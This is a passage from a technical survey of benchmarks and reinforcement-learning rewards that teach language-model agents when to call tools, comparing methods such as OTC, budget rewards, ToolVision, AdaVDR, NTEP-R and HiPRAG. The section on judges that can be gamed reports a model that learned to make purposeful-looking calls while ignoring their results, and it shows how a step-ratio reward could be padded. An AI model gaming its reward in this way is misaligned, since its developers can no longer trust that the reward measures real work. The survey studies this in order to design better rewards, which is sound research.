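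Long and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their judge classed 78.8% of the final model's calls as necessary and used, although the model could answer about half the questions without tools. Judges of this kind seem to measure whether a call supplied relevant evidence, which is a looser standard than whether the model needed the call.

### Benchmarks on whether to call at all

Researchers have built test sets for deciding when to call a tool since at least MetaTool (2023), which tests both whether a model should use a tool and which one. WTU-Eval (2024) mixes questions that require tools with general questions that don't. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) also tests what a model should do instead of calling a tool. Each of its 3,652 test questions offers four responses: a tool call, a follow-up question, an admission that the model can't answer with the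 tools it has, and a direct answer. The mismatches between questions and available tools are subtle. For example, a model with access to student records may receive a question about grades.

The open models scored between 43% and 51%. GPT-4-Turbo scored 64.3% and GPT-4o scored 61.3% on a smaller set of 300 questions, where a judge classified their free-form responses. These models are now old, but their errors are still informative. The Llama models called tools too often. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, chose a tool call on 67% of the questions that came with no tools. The Qwen models often correctly avoided a tool call but then chose the wrong alternative.

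When2Call does not measure overuse as defined above, because every question needs a tool and the direct answer is always wrong. Ross and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer alone, such as calculations. The labels also contain errors. From a manual check, Ross and colleagues estimate that 92% of the questions and 94% of the answers are sound.

Training on When2Call can make a model too reluctant to call tools. Training a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate its examples raised the model's When2Call score from 47.8% to 67.8%, but lowered its accuracy at writing required calls on the Berkeley leaderboard from 57.9% to 51.7%. Preference training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's When2Call score from 49.1% to 70.0% without reducing its accuracy on required calls.

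ToolFailBench and When2Tool, the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, include tasks that need no tool, but their results depend on the instructions and on how obvious those tasks are. In Soni's test, the prompt told models when to call a tool and when to answer directly, and 17 of the 19 models had overuse rates of 1.6% or less. Qwen2.5-7B made no unnecessary calls in this test, but a version of the same model made about 1.5 calls per school arithmetic problem in Zeng and colleagues' experiments. A low overuse rate on one benchmark therefore doesn't mean that a model will avoid unnecessary calls elsewhere.

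### A combination and its cost

The best starting point is to run the model repeatedly with and without tools, on a mix of questions it can answer alone and questions it can't. These runs supply the labels for both rates. Forcing the model to answer at different points in a rollout then shows where its answer settled, and checking the record reveals repeated queries and unused results. A judge can examine the calls these checks flag, as long as people review a sample of its labels. If a call still looks doubtful, an evaluator can delete it or blank its result and let the model continue.

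Other tests cover what this combination misses. Pairs of prompts with and without a cue show whether a model's tool use depends on wording. Tests with irrelevant tools catch unsuitable calls, and replayed conversations include requests that test designers did not anticipate. When there is no reference answer, a probe can roughly estimate whether a call is needed.

The paired runs are the main expense. For 1,000 questions, eight runs in each condition make 16,000 rollouts. At 2.73 calls per rollout with tools, that is about 21,800 calls, or roughly $220 if each is a web search at OpenAI's listed price, plus the cost of running the model. Forcing answers in one tool-using rollout per question adds about 3,700 one-letter replies, and judging every call in those rollouts takes about 2,700 requests. Testing 200 doubtful calls, with eight continuations that keep each call and eight that delete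 it, adds 3,200 partial rollouts. Developers have to repeat the baseline whenever the model changes, so during training they might check the records continuously and do the paired runs only for a few selected versions.

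## Rewards that charge for every call

The simplest remedy for overuse is to penalize each call instead of rewarding it. This requires no judge of whether a call was necessary and no tests of what the model can do alone, because the harness already records how many calls a rollout made. Zeng and colleagues cut calls sharply with a penalty of 0.05 per call, and other researchers have tried different formulas and fixed budgets. The effect depends heavily on whether the penalty also applies to wrong answers.

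### Subtracting a price or scaling the reward

A developer can subtract the price from every rollout's reward, or use it to scale down the reward for a right answer:

subtracted: reward = correct − p · n

scaled: reward = correct · (1 − p · n)

*correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of calls, and p is the penalty per call. A right answer gets the same reward under both formulas. With p = 0.1, a wrong answer after four calls gets −0.4 under the first formula and 0 under the second.

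That difference can determine whether a model searches at all. Suppose four searches give a 30% chance of answering a hard question correctly, while an immediate guess is right 2% of the time. The average rewards are as follows.

| Price | Four searches | Immediate guess |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracted | 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 | 0.02 |
| Scaled | 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 | 0.02 |

With the subtracted price, training favours the guess, and accuracy on such questions falls from 30% to 2%.

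GRPO makes this worse, because many groups on hard questions contain no right answer. Four wrong rollouts with 0, 1, 2 and 3 calls receive rewards of 0, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, which give them advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training therefore most strongly reinforces the rollout that made no calls. The size of the penalty again makes no difference, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With the scaled penalty, all four rollouts receive 0 and the group has no effect on training.

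Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) observed this problem in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*. When they added a reward for making few calls to the reward for correctness, their model earned more by making fewer calls without answering correctly. They switched to scaling the correctness reward according to the number of calls.

Subtracting a fixed penalty for each call can be reasonable in principle, because it rewards calls only when their gain exceeds their cost. With a penalty of 0.1 per search, four searches are worth making only if they raise accuracy by more than 40 percentage points. If each search really cost a tenth of what a right answer is worth, giving up would be sensible. But OpenAI charges about one cent per search, so a penalty of 0.1 would value a right answer at ten cents. Scaling the reward requires a relative gain in accuracy instead, so,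 like Zeng and colleagues' penalty, it discourages calls least on hard questions.

Scaling has the opposite weakness. It lowers the reward only for right answers, so it does not directly discourage long rollouts that fail. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026, a different group from TL-Training's) tested Qwen3.5-9B on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that require web pages, files and code. The untrained model made 8.26 calls per question. Of these, 3.11 were in rollouts that reached the limit of 20 calls, and almost all of those rollouts ended in a wrong answer.

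### OTC and the fewest calls that worked

Wang, Qian and colleagues call their method OTC, for optimal tool calls. It assumes that each combination of question and model has a smallest number of calls that leads to a right answer. OTC estimates this number, n, as the fewest calls in any correct rollout on that question so far, and lowers it whenever a correct rollout uses fewer. For a rollout with m calls, the reward simplifies to

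reward = correct · sin(π · m / (m + n)) if n is above 0

reward = correct · cos(π · m / (2m + c)) if n is 0

where c is the maximum number of calls allowed. If n is 2, a right answer earns 1 with two calls, 0.95 with three and 0.87 with four. If n is 0 and c is 4, it earns 1 with no call, 0.87 with one and 0.50 with four.

The estimate is fragile because a single lucky guess permanently sets n to 0. If a model guesses a fact correctly 5% of the time, eight attempts without a search will succeed at least once about a third of the time. The small penalty for searching limits the effect of this error. If searching raises accuracy from 5% to 60%, one search still earns 0.87 × 0.60 = 0.52 on average, compared with 0.05 for guessing.

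The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to search, and Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to run code. They compared each with a model trained on correctness alone. Some runs used GRPO and others used PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate rewards. PPO doesn't compare several rollouts on the same question, so the PPO runs always use the formula for n = 0. The search tests are Natural Questions, which mostly asks for single facts, and HotpotQA, which asks questions that link two facts.

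| Model and algorithm | Test | Accuracy, without and with OTC | Calls per question, without and with OTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B search, PPO | Natural Questions | 40.3%, 35.5% | 1.74, 1.01 |
| 7B search, PPO | Natural Questions | 44.9%, 44.6% | 3.28, 1.04 |
| 7B search, PPO | HotpotQA | 38.0%, 38.3% | 3.74, 1.46 |
| 7B search, GRPO | HotpotQA | 34.1%, 36.6% | 2.11, 1.01 |
| 1.5B code, GRPO | AIME 2024 | 23.3%, 20.0% | 2.2, 1.1 |
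| 7B code, GRPO | AIME 2024 | 36.7%, 36.7% | 2.1, 0.7 |
| 7B code, GRPO | AIME 2025 | 26.7%, 23.3% | 2.1, 0.8 |

The 7B search models made 52% to 68% fewer calls and lost almost no accuracy. The smaller search model lost nearly five points on Natural Questions under PPO. Each difference on AIME amounts to one question. Some of the reduction in searches may come from the prompt, because the researchers also changed it to tell the model to make every search count. The accuracy gain under GRPO may come partly from more stable training, since they report that OTC delayed a collapse that otherwise came early.

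The OTC paper also proposes a measure called tool productivity, the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls. For the 7B search model trained with PPO, it rose from 0.136 to 0.429 on Natural Questions, a 215% increase. The ratio is easy to compute but gives too much weight to avoiding calls. A model that got 20% of the questions right and searched on one in ten would score 2.0, more than four times the OTC model's score, despite having less than half its accuracy. The ratio is undefined if a model makes no calls. It also credits the tool with answers the model could have given alone, so it is useful only when reported alongside accuracy.

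### Rewards for staying within a budget

A reward with a budget penalizes calls, or use of some other resource, mainly once a rollout exceeds a set amount. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven rewards on Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Most of the tasks came from AppWorld, where an agent writes Python code to operate simulated apps such as a music player or a payment service. The researchers trained separate models for budgets on tokens, tool calls and steps (blocks of code). They also trained models to move through BabyAI, a grid of rooms described in text, with a budget on turns. Every model received its total and remaining budget at each turn.

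One of the eleven rewards depended on success alone. The table lists the other ten by their names in the paper. The third column shows the reward for a success that uses one and a half times the budget. The last two columns cover eight experiments and compare the rates of success within a given budget. One shows how often each reward produced the highest rate, and the other shows how many percentage points it fell short of the best reward on average.

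| Reward | Rule | Success at 1.5 times the budget | Best | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | Adds a learned charge for overspending to one that grows with the excess, each at most 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 10.8% | 2.92 |
| Gate | Gives 0 to any rollout over budget | 0 | 12.4% | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | Charges from the first unit spent, reaching 0.5 at the budget | 0.25 | 11.6% | 3.75 |
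| Sigmoid-Gate | Charges only beyond the budget, rising smoothly towards 1 | 0.54 | 20.1% | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | Charges smoothly from the start, reaching 0.5 at the budget | 0.27 | 14.0% | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | Shrinks the reward for a success as the excess grows | 0.37 | 7.8% | 4.32 |
| Gate-Neg | Gives −1 to any rollout over budget | −1 | 16.1% | 6.00 |
| Rate | Makes a learned charge for overspending, at most 1 | 0 to 1 | 3.1% | 7.46 |
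| Trunc | Stops the rollout at the budget | Cannot occur | 6.6% | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | Charges in proportion to the excess, at most 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.1% | 14.01 |

Sigmoid-Gate, the sigmoid penalty that most often came out best, uses the function σ from the earlier formulas. If C is the amount spent divided by the budget, the charge beyond the budget is

charge = 2σ(2(C − 1)) − 1

This is 0 at the budget, 0.24 at 25% over, 0.46 at 50% over and 0.76 at double the budget. A slight overrun therefore lowers the reward only a little, and a success always scores higher than a failure that used the same amount.

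The fixed penalty, Gate-Neg, generally kept models within budget most reliably, but models trained with it completed fewer tasks. Suppose an agent near its limit can stop and fail, or continue with a 30% chance of success within budget and a 40% chance of overrunning. Continuing earns 0.30 on average under Gate, but 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 under Gate-Neg, so an agent trained with Gate-Neg does better to stop. Lamb and colleagues suggest that this kind of hesitation near the limit explains the lower completion rate.

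The stronger rewards clearly beat both the untrained models and training for success alone. Their ranking is much less certain because most comparisons rest on one training run. Three runs of Linear-Mag differed by around ten percentage points at intermediate budgets, while only about one point separates the top four.

### Underuse and guessing

*Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that giving the same penalty for every call also suppresses useful calls on hard questions, where few rollouts succeed and the model still has to find out what works. *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) makes the same objection to OTC and cites a 14.2% relative fall in its accuracy on AIME. The drop was from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one question out of 30.

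Ye and colleagues provide stronger evidence from reimplementing OTC on Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. On GAIA, it cut calls by 39% to 50% and slightly raised success rates at all three sizes. On tests that the models had not trained for, it removed too many calls. On HotpotQA, the 4B model's tool calls fell from 2.89 to 0.77 per question, and its accuracy fell from 45.2% to 30.6%. With 500 questions, this drop is unlikely to be due to chance. HotpotQA questions usually need only two facts, so there were few spare calls to remove. The harm therefore depends on how many of the original calls were redundant as well as on how difficult the questions are.

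Discouraging calls through the prompt has a similar effect. Sun and colleagues found that for each fewer call per task, Qwen3-4B lost 17.3 percentage points of accuracy on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones.

The 27B model cut its calls even further during OTC training. After step 300, it made only 0.01 calls per rollout, so it was answering almost every question without looking anything up. Ye and colleagues had to test an earlier version instead. The two smaller models did not collapse in this way.

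Under OTC's formula, this is not the best policy when a call clearly improves accuracy, so the cause is probably how training proceeded. The estimate n is based on the model's own rollouts and can only fall. Once no rollout in a group makes a call, the group contains no evidence of how much a call would have helped. Ye and colleagues suspect both mechanisms but did not test them separately.

### Packing more into one call

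A penalty for each call can teach a model to do more with each one. Lamb and colleagues measured this under step budgets, where a block of code counts as one step however many app functions it uses. The model trained only for success used about one function per step. The models trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate and Dual used about 1.9 with a budget of ten steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. All the models had been prompted to combine independent operations, so this was the intended behavior. Wang, Qian and colleagues give an example in which their PPO model replaced several vague searches with a single, more informative query.

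Packing saves time when the operations don't depend on each other, but it prevents the agent from reacting to each result before the next operation runs. In BabyAI, the agent sees nothing between the moves in a block, and one invalid move cancels the whole block. In an AppWorld rollout with two steps left, the model put several deletions in one block. If the first had removed the wrong item, the agent could not have noticed before the others ran. Lamb and colleagues do not report any harm from packing, and success within budget rose overall.

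### One price for unlike calls

Packing saves nothing when the budget counts every function separately, as Lamb and colleagues' tool-call budgets do. But these budgets deduct one unit whether the agent reads a function's documentation, sends a payment or deletes a file. The instructions ask the agent to read the documentation before using a function, so following them uses up part of the budget. The same problem would arise in the earlier refund example, where looking up the right charge would use as much of the budget as issuing the refund.

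Any count of calls has this weakness, but the harm is still hypothetical because none of these studies measured whether a flat penalty per call made models skip checks before risky actions. A developer could set a separate penalty for each tool, as the gain-against-cost rule requires, but a penalty based on money or waiting time would still be small for a quick, irreversible action. Lamb and colleagues leave factors such as money and delay to future work.

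### Small, capped and user-set prices

The main defence of penalizing tool calls is that the worst results come from penalties that are too large or that outweigh correctness. Zeng and colleagues applied a penalty of 0.05 only to correct answers, which changed average accuracy by about one point. *LightSearcher* (2025), a method for training search models, penalizes only calls beyond the smallest number that has already led to a good answer. Lamb and colleagues cap the learned penalties in Rate and Dual so that a success over budget never scores below a failure within it.

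Under standard GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies a small penalty for each call just as it magnifies a bonus for calls. When every rollout in a group is correct, those with more calls than average receive negative advantages. Fang and Sun therefore compute separate advantages for correctness and for calls, and limit the call advantage to roughly the size of the correctness advantage. They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could make at most one call, with a penalty that already exempted the hardest questions.

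| Training | AIME 2024: accuracy, calls | AIME 2025: accuracy, calls |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 26.7%, 0.90 | 26.7%, 0.97 |
| Penalty without the limit | 30.0%, 0.33 | 20.0%, 0.27 |
| Penalty with the limit | 33.3%, 0.50 | 26.7%, 0.70 |

Accuracy differs by only one or two questions on each test. The better evidence is that training broke down near step 1,100 without the limit but remained stable with it. Lamb and colleagues avoid the problem more simply by not dividing by the standard deviation.

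Developers can also let the user choose how heavily tool calls are penalized. Ye and colleagues train one model with two effort tags, "low" and "high", and penalize each call 2.25 times as heavily under the low tag. The penalty scales a right answer's reward by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, and a failure can never score higher than a success. On GAIA, their 9B model scored 40.2% with 8.26 calls before training. After training, it scored 39.8% with 3.42 calls on low and 43.8% with 4.44 on high. But the penalty caused underuse on 2Wiki, another test that requires linking facts, where the same model's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 63.2% on low and 70.4% on high.

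The models trained with budgets respond to limits they never saw in training, so a user can allow more calls for a harder task. But most of Lamb and colleagues' rewards don't penalize calls until the budget runs out. With a budget of ten, a success after ten calls receives the same reward as a success after one, so a generous budget does not discourage needless calls. A tight budget prevents them, but also prevents calls that a hard task needs. To set the right budget, the user would have to know in advance how many calls the task requires.

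## Rewards that depend on whether the call was needed

A fixed penalty per call is the same for looking up today's exchange rate as for looking up the capital of France. The alternative is to estimate whether each call was needed and set its reward or penalty accordingly. Yang and colleagues do this with a penalty of 0.5 for calls that a judge labels unnecessary, and CodeVision does it with a bonus for optional tools, based on a comparison of eight rollouts on the same question. Four other methods use more elaborate estimates. ToolVision estimates need for a whole question, AdaVDR for a single call, NTEP-R for a piece of evidence and HiPRAG for a reasoning step.

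### Comparing answers with and without tools

*ToolVision* (Mao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open image model, to write code that can read text in an image, find or count objects, estimate depth or edit the image. The model first imitated 4,057 examples. The researchers then froze it and measured whether tools helped on each question they planned to use in reinforcement learning.

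The model answered each question 16 times with tools disabled. If it was right eight times or fewer, it made eight more attempts with optional tools. The questions were then sorted into three groups based on these attempts.

| Group | Right without tools | Right answers when tools were optional | Questions | Weight *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong need | 0 to 8 of 16 | At least two with a tool, at most one without | 8,460 | 0.5 |
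| Weak need | 0 to 8 of 16 | Exactly one with a tool | 6,481 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary | 9 to 15 of 16 | Not tested | 9,980 | 0 |

The researchers dropped questions that the model always got right, as well as hard ones on which tools brought no clear benefit. The reward for a rollout with n calls is

reward = correct + 0.2 · format + w · success − 0.05 · max(0, n − 6)

where *success* is 1 if the answer is right, the rollout used at least one tool and no call produced an error. On a strong-need question, a right answer earns 1.7 with a tool and 1.2 without one. On an ordinary question, it earns 1.2 either way.

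The reward therefore doesn't encourage tool calls on ordinary questions, but it doesn't penalize the first six calls either. The penalty for further calls applied to only 0.15% of training rollouts. On ordinary questions, the model in effect trains on an outcome reward, which Hu and colleagues found tends not to eliminate harmless calls.

To test whether the sorting mattered, Mao and colleagues trained another version with a weight of 0.2 on every question. ToolVision's own weights average 0.22 over the training set, so the two versions differ mainly in how the bonus is spread across questions. The table shows percent accuracy on five of the nine tests.

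| Version | V\* | HR-Bench 8K | Charts (ChartQA) | Real-world scenes (MME-RealWorld-CN) | Scientific figures (ArxivQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.5 | 68.1 | 88.6 | 57.4 | 58.3 |
| After imitation | 77.0 | 69.5 | 87.8 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Same bonus on every question | 77.0 | 68.6 | 88.4 | 50.6 | 69.1 |
| Bonus according to need | 85.9 | 75.9 | 90.1 | 68.7 | 74.5 |

The version with the uniform bonus did worse on all nine tests. It also performed pointless operations more often, such as displaying the original image again. Without a bonus for tool use, tool calls fell to zero, as they had for Pixel Reasoner. This is good evidence that a bonus works better when it depends on need, although the comparison appears to use only one training run per reward.

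A weakness of the sorting rule is that it counts how many right answers used a tool when tools were optional, without directly comparing accuracy with and without tools. Models often call tools they don't need after imitation training, although Mao and colleagues reason that a model able to answer alone will do so at this stage, because nothing has yet rewarded it for calling. Suppose a model calls a tool in every attempt, gets no benefit from it and is right 25% of the time. It will produce at least two right answers in eight attempts 63% of the time, and the rule will then label the question as strong need. The rule also sets no limit on right answers without a tool for the weak group.

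The finished model still seems to make many calls it could skip. It used its text-reading tool on 84% of the questions in OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, although the original model already scored 81.9%. It therefore made a call that the original model apparently didn't need on roughly two-thirds of the questions. Mao and colleagues don't report how the finished model scores without tools, so the amount of remaining overuse is unknown.

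### Half credit for calls the model could skip

A label for the whole question can't distinguish a useful call from a wasted one in the same rollout. AdaVDR, the video research agent from Zhang and colleagues, gets closer to that by scoring each call. The reward combines the bypass test described earlier with a check on evidence:

credit for a call = evidence · need

The researchers divide each rollout into segments in which the model looks for one clue, such as the identity of a person in the video. *Evidence* is 1 if the model found a correct clue that had not been credited to an earlier segment, and 0 otherwise. *Need* is 1 if the model could not recover the information without the call and 0.5 if it could.

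Suppose a model crops a person out of a video frame, identifies them with an image search, and searches the web for their birthplace twice. If the model could have recognised the person from the video, the crop and the image search earn 0.5 each. The first web search earns 1 if the model didn't know the birthplace, and the repeat earns 0.

Some tools succeed more often than others, so the researchers divide each credit by the typical size of credits for that tool (the root mean square over the batch). They then rescale the credits to match the average size of the outcome advantage and add them to the tokens of the call:

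advantage = outcome advantage + 0.3 · scaled credit

The table compares AdaVDR with a version that gave full credit whether or not the model needed the call. VideoDR and VDR-EE are sets of questions that require both a video and the web.

| | VideoDR: without and with the need weight | VDR-EE: without and with the need weight |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary evidence segments | 54.9%, 65.9% | 50.8%, 65.9% |
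| Necessary calls | 54.6%, 76.2% | 53.2%, 74.5% |
| Turns per question | 13.67, 11.67 | 15.43, 13.26 |
| Accuracy | 59.0%, 66.0% | 52.0%, 55.2% |

The accuracy gains amount to seven questions out of 100 on VideoDR and eight out of 250 on VDR-EE. The change in tool calls is clearer. In one snapshot from training, the version with the need weight made 200 web searches and 164 page visits, compared with 344 and 69 for the version without it. Total calls differed little, at 568 and 595.

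Still, no call receives negative credit. A call that the model could have skipped earns half a bonus if it finds a correct new clue. Such calls rose from 5.6% of all calls in the first ten rounds of training to 12.2% in rounds 40 to 49. Part of the rise may reflect the model learning to do more by itself, but the reward did little to discourage them. The need weight limited growth in the number of turns, but the model still took more turns after reinforcement learning than before, up from 10.18 to 11.67 on VideoDR and from 10.81 to 13.26 on VDR-EE.

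A credit of 0.5 for skippable calls gave higher accuracy than 0.2 or 0.6. On VideoDR, lowering the credit from 0.5 to 0.2 reduced calls per question from 10.67 to 9.10, but accuracy fell from 66% to 61%. At 0.6, calls rose to 11.75 and accuracy was 62%. VDR-EE showed the same pattern. With so few questions, the exact optimum is uncertain, and 0.5 may be partly fitted to these two tests.

Removing needless calls from the imitation examples did not help on its own either. A model trained on the trimmed examples scored 48% on VideoDR, compared with 50% for one trained on the untrimmed ones. Zhang and colleagues got their best imitation result, 52%, by combining trimmed examples with examples of recovery from failed calls.

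### Paying for the evidence a question requires

Long and colleagues base their reward, NTEP-R, on the evidence instead of the model's abilities. The reward uses a list for each training question, and each entry gives a goal, a suitable tool and the information the model should extract. A teacher model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes the list from the trained model's early rollouts. It cuts successful rollouts down to their essential steps and fills in the missing steps of failed ones.

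During reinforcement learning, a judge model checks each call twice. Before the call, it checks whether the model's stated intention and request address a goal on the list. Afterwards, it checks whether the model's next piece of reasoning contains the required information. For a list with N entries, the reward is

process reward = (0.7 · information + 0.3 · goals − 0.3 · misses − 0.1 · repeats) / N

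*Information* counts the entries the model has extracted, and *goals* counts the entries it has targeted. *Misses* counts calls that match no open goal, and *repeats* counts further attempts at a goal the model has targeted but not yet achieved. Half of the result is added to the rewards for a correct answer and proper format.

The earlier question about the birthplace of a film's director has two entries, the director's name and the birthplace. A rollout might go as follows.

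| Call | What happens | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the film | The model notes the director's name. | 0.3 + 0.7 |
| Search for the director's birthplace | The result contains the birthplace, but the model overlooks it. | 0.3 |
| The same search again | The model notes the birthplace. | 0.7 − 0.1 |
| The same search again | No goal is left open. | −0.3 |

The points add up to 1.6. Dividing by two entries gives 0.8, so the rollout gains 0.4, compared with 0.5 for two clean searches. The third call was worth making despite the deduction. By this formula, a retry raises the expected reward whenever its chance of success is above one in seven (0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1).

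Long and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on 4,855 questions that require search. The model averaged 70.3% over seven tests, compared with 68.3% for SenseNova-MARS-8B, which was trained to use the same kinds of tools. It also made fewer calls per question, with 1.89 versus 2.54 on search tests and 1.08 versus 1.86 on image tests. A judge then labelled every call in 300 rollouts from each of four models.

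| Model | Calls per rollout | Needed and used | Redundant | Wrong tool | Right answer with every call needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.16 | 63.8% | 4.9% | 24.6% | 50.0% |
| SenseNova-MARS-8B | 2.24 | 69.0% | 8.8% | 18.2% | 39.0% |
| NTEP-R without the repeat penalty | 2.35 | 60.2% | 13.5% | 17.9% | 29.3% |
| NTEP-R | 1.59 | 78.8% | 1.0% | 14.5% | 58.7% |

The last column is a share of rollouts, and the other percentages are shares of calls. The repeat penalty nearly eliminated redundant calls. Training with the evidence reward but without the penalty apparently increased repetition, since only 4.9% of the original model's calls were redundant. The model trained without the penalty also had a smaller share of useful calls than the original model.

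Raising the limit from 5 turns to 20 left the average number of calls at about 1.55. Long and colleagues also tested whether the model could use a zoom tool that it had not seen in training. With the tool, accuracy on image tests rose from 75.0% to 82.3%, while calls fell from 1.68 to 1.29 per question. They present this as a sign that the model learned a general habit of seeking evidence. However, the original model had scored 81.4% on the same tests without tools, so most of the rise only made up for the accuracy lost by using the search tools.

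### Scoring the searches a model skips

These three rewards penalise a model for relying on a false memory only through the final answer. *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind *To Call or Not to Call*) scores both the steps that include a search and the steps that don't. The team trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters on factual questions, with Wikipedia as the search source. The models had to divide their reasoning into marked steps, each ending in a conclusion, so that a program could separate the two kinds of step.

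When a step includes a search, the researchers give the query to the current model as a standalone question, without the search tool. GPT-4.1 mini then judges whether the answer means the same as the conclusion the model reached after searching. If it does, the search counts as needless. The model gets only one attempt, so any single label is noisy. But over many rollouts, a search loses credit about as often as the model would have reached the same conclusion without it, which is a reasonable way to treat facts the model gets right only some of the time.

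For a step without a search, GPT-5 mini checks the facts and the logic. If either is wrong, the step counts as a missed search. The reward is

reward = 0.8 · correct + 0.2 · format + 0.4 · correct · format · (good steps / all steps)

A right answer in the proper format earns 1.3 if three of its four steps were good and 1.4 if all four were. A wrong answer earns at most 0.2, no matter how well the model searched.

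The table gives averages over seven tests. An answer counts as right if it contains the reference answer, which favors long answers that name several candidates.

| Model and step bonus | Accuracy | Search steps that were needless | Steps without search that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 61.2% | 5.2% | 43.3% |
| 7B, all steps | 67.2% | 2.3% | 32.6% |
| 3B, none | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
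| 3B, all steps | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |
| 3B, search steps only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| 3B, steps without search only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |

The paper's summary compares the 2.3% rate of needless searches with a rate of over 27% in earlier work. In the same setup, the rate fell only from 5.2% to 2.3%, because few searches were needless by this test to begin with. The number of searches per question is a better measure of the savings. The 3B model made 1.75, compared with 2.45 for Search-R1 built on the same base model.

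Most of the gain in accuracy came from checking what the model wrote from memory. Rewarding only the avoidance of needless searches left accuracy slightly below the version with no step bonus and made the model's unsearched steps less reliable. The 3B model trained on all steps and the one trained only on search steps have identical rates of needless search on each of the seven tests. Separately trained models would hardly ever match so exactly, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

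### Judges that can be wrong or gamed

When a reward depends on an estimate of whether a call was needed, a model in training will exploit what the estimate misses. Long and colleagues saw this when they removed the reward for extracting information and the penalty for repeats, leaving only the check on whether calls addressed a goal. The process reward climbed to about 1.6, while the reward for right answers collapsed after roughly 100 steps. The model had learned to make calls that looked purposeful and to ignore what they returned. By the end of training, it made 5.36 calls per question and averaged 34.6% on the search tests, compared with 59.4% for the model trained with the full reward.

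HiPRAG's formula can also be exploited, because the bonus depends on the share of steps that are good. A right answer with one needless search and one good step earns 1.2. If the model adds two steps that state obvious truths, three of four steps are good and it earns 1.3, although it has made the same needless search. Wu and colleagues report the number of searches but not the number of steps, so it is unclear whether their models learned to add such steps.

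They report that people agreed with the judge on 98.3% of its decisions about needless searches. But by the method's own count, only about 5% of searches were needless, so a judge that never flagged one would be right about 95% of the time. It is more reassuring that the trained 3B model's accuracy fell by only 0.7 points when two much smaller open models replaced the judges.

AdaVDR's human check is more informative. Three annotators looked at 50 calls for each type of tool and agreed with 92% to 98% of the credits. They could see what the model had answered without the call.

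Three of the methods also train and evaluate the model with much the same measure. HiPRAG's rates of needless and missed searches come from the same two GPT models that scored the training steps. AdaVDR computes its shares of necessary calls with the criterion that set its training weights. Long and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-Plus as the judge for both the training reward and the later scoring of open-ended answers, and they seem to have used it for the 300-rollout audit as well. If a model has learned to exploit a judge's mistakes, these figures will improve without any real improvement in its tool use.

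Accuracy is a more independent check when it is measured by matching a reference answer, as in HiPRAG and the image tests in Long and colleagues' evaluation. ToolVision is least exposed to the problem because it measures the need for a call by counting correct answers, although it uses a judge when simple matching can't determine whether an answer is correct.

### Old labels and fixed lists

ToolVision measures need once, before training, but the model's abilities change as it trains. Suppose that by the end of training the model answers a strong-need question correctly 95% of the time without a tool and 70% of the time with one. Leaving aside the format term, which is the same in both cases, its average reward is 0.95 without the tool and 0.70 × 1.5 = 1.05 with it, so training still favours the call. This could well happen, since DeepEyes also became more accurate without its tool during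 training.

AdaVDR and HiPRAG avoid this problem by testing the current model. In principle, this creates a different problem, because a model that gets worse at answering alone will have more of its calls counted as necessary. But neither method reinforces the answers the model gives in these tests, so training doesn't directly push the model to get them wrong.

A fixed list of evidence can penalise a good route that the teacher didn't include. Under NTEP-R, each call can earn credit for only one entry. If a single well-worded search returns both the film director's name and the birthplace, the model gains 0.25, half of what it would gain from finding them in two searches. If a search rules out another director of the same name, it matches no entry and the model loses points. The lists don't prescribe the wording of queries, however, and the reward for a right answer is larger than any one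 of these deductions. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the lists depends on the teacher, particularly where it had to reconstruct the steps of a failed rollout. In a larger set of questions that they used for some experiments, 38% of the lists came from failed rollouts.

Answering from memory loses even more reward, so NTEP-R does little to teach a model when not to search, although it does teach it to search efficiently. A model that already knows the birthplace and makes no calls gets no process reward, while one that carries out both listed searches gains 0.5. If a right answer earns 1, searching earns more on average even when it lowers accuracy from 100% to 60%, because 0.6 + 0.5 is more than 1. The model also had almost no practice at questions that need no tool, because only five of the 4,855 training questions had an empty list.

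### The price of measuring need

ToolVision used more rollouts to label its questions than to train with reinforcement learning. The 24,921 questions in the final set required 16 attempts each without tools, and the 14,941 in the two need groups required eight more each with tools. The total was about 518,000 rollouts, excluding those for discarded questions. Training up to the tested version used about 184,000. Attempts without tools take less compute, but refreshing the labels during training would mean repeating much of this work.

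Testing whether a call was needed can take much less computation when it is done inside the training loop. In HiPRAG, the standalone answers and the judge's decisions took 42 of the 325 seconds in each training step, or 13%. The queries are short, and HiPRAG runs them in batches and the judges in parallel. AdaVDR saves some work by running part of its bypass test once for all rollouts on a question. NTEP-R needs a judge's verdict before and after each call, but only during training.

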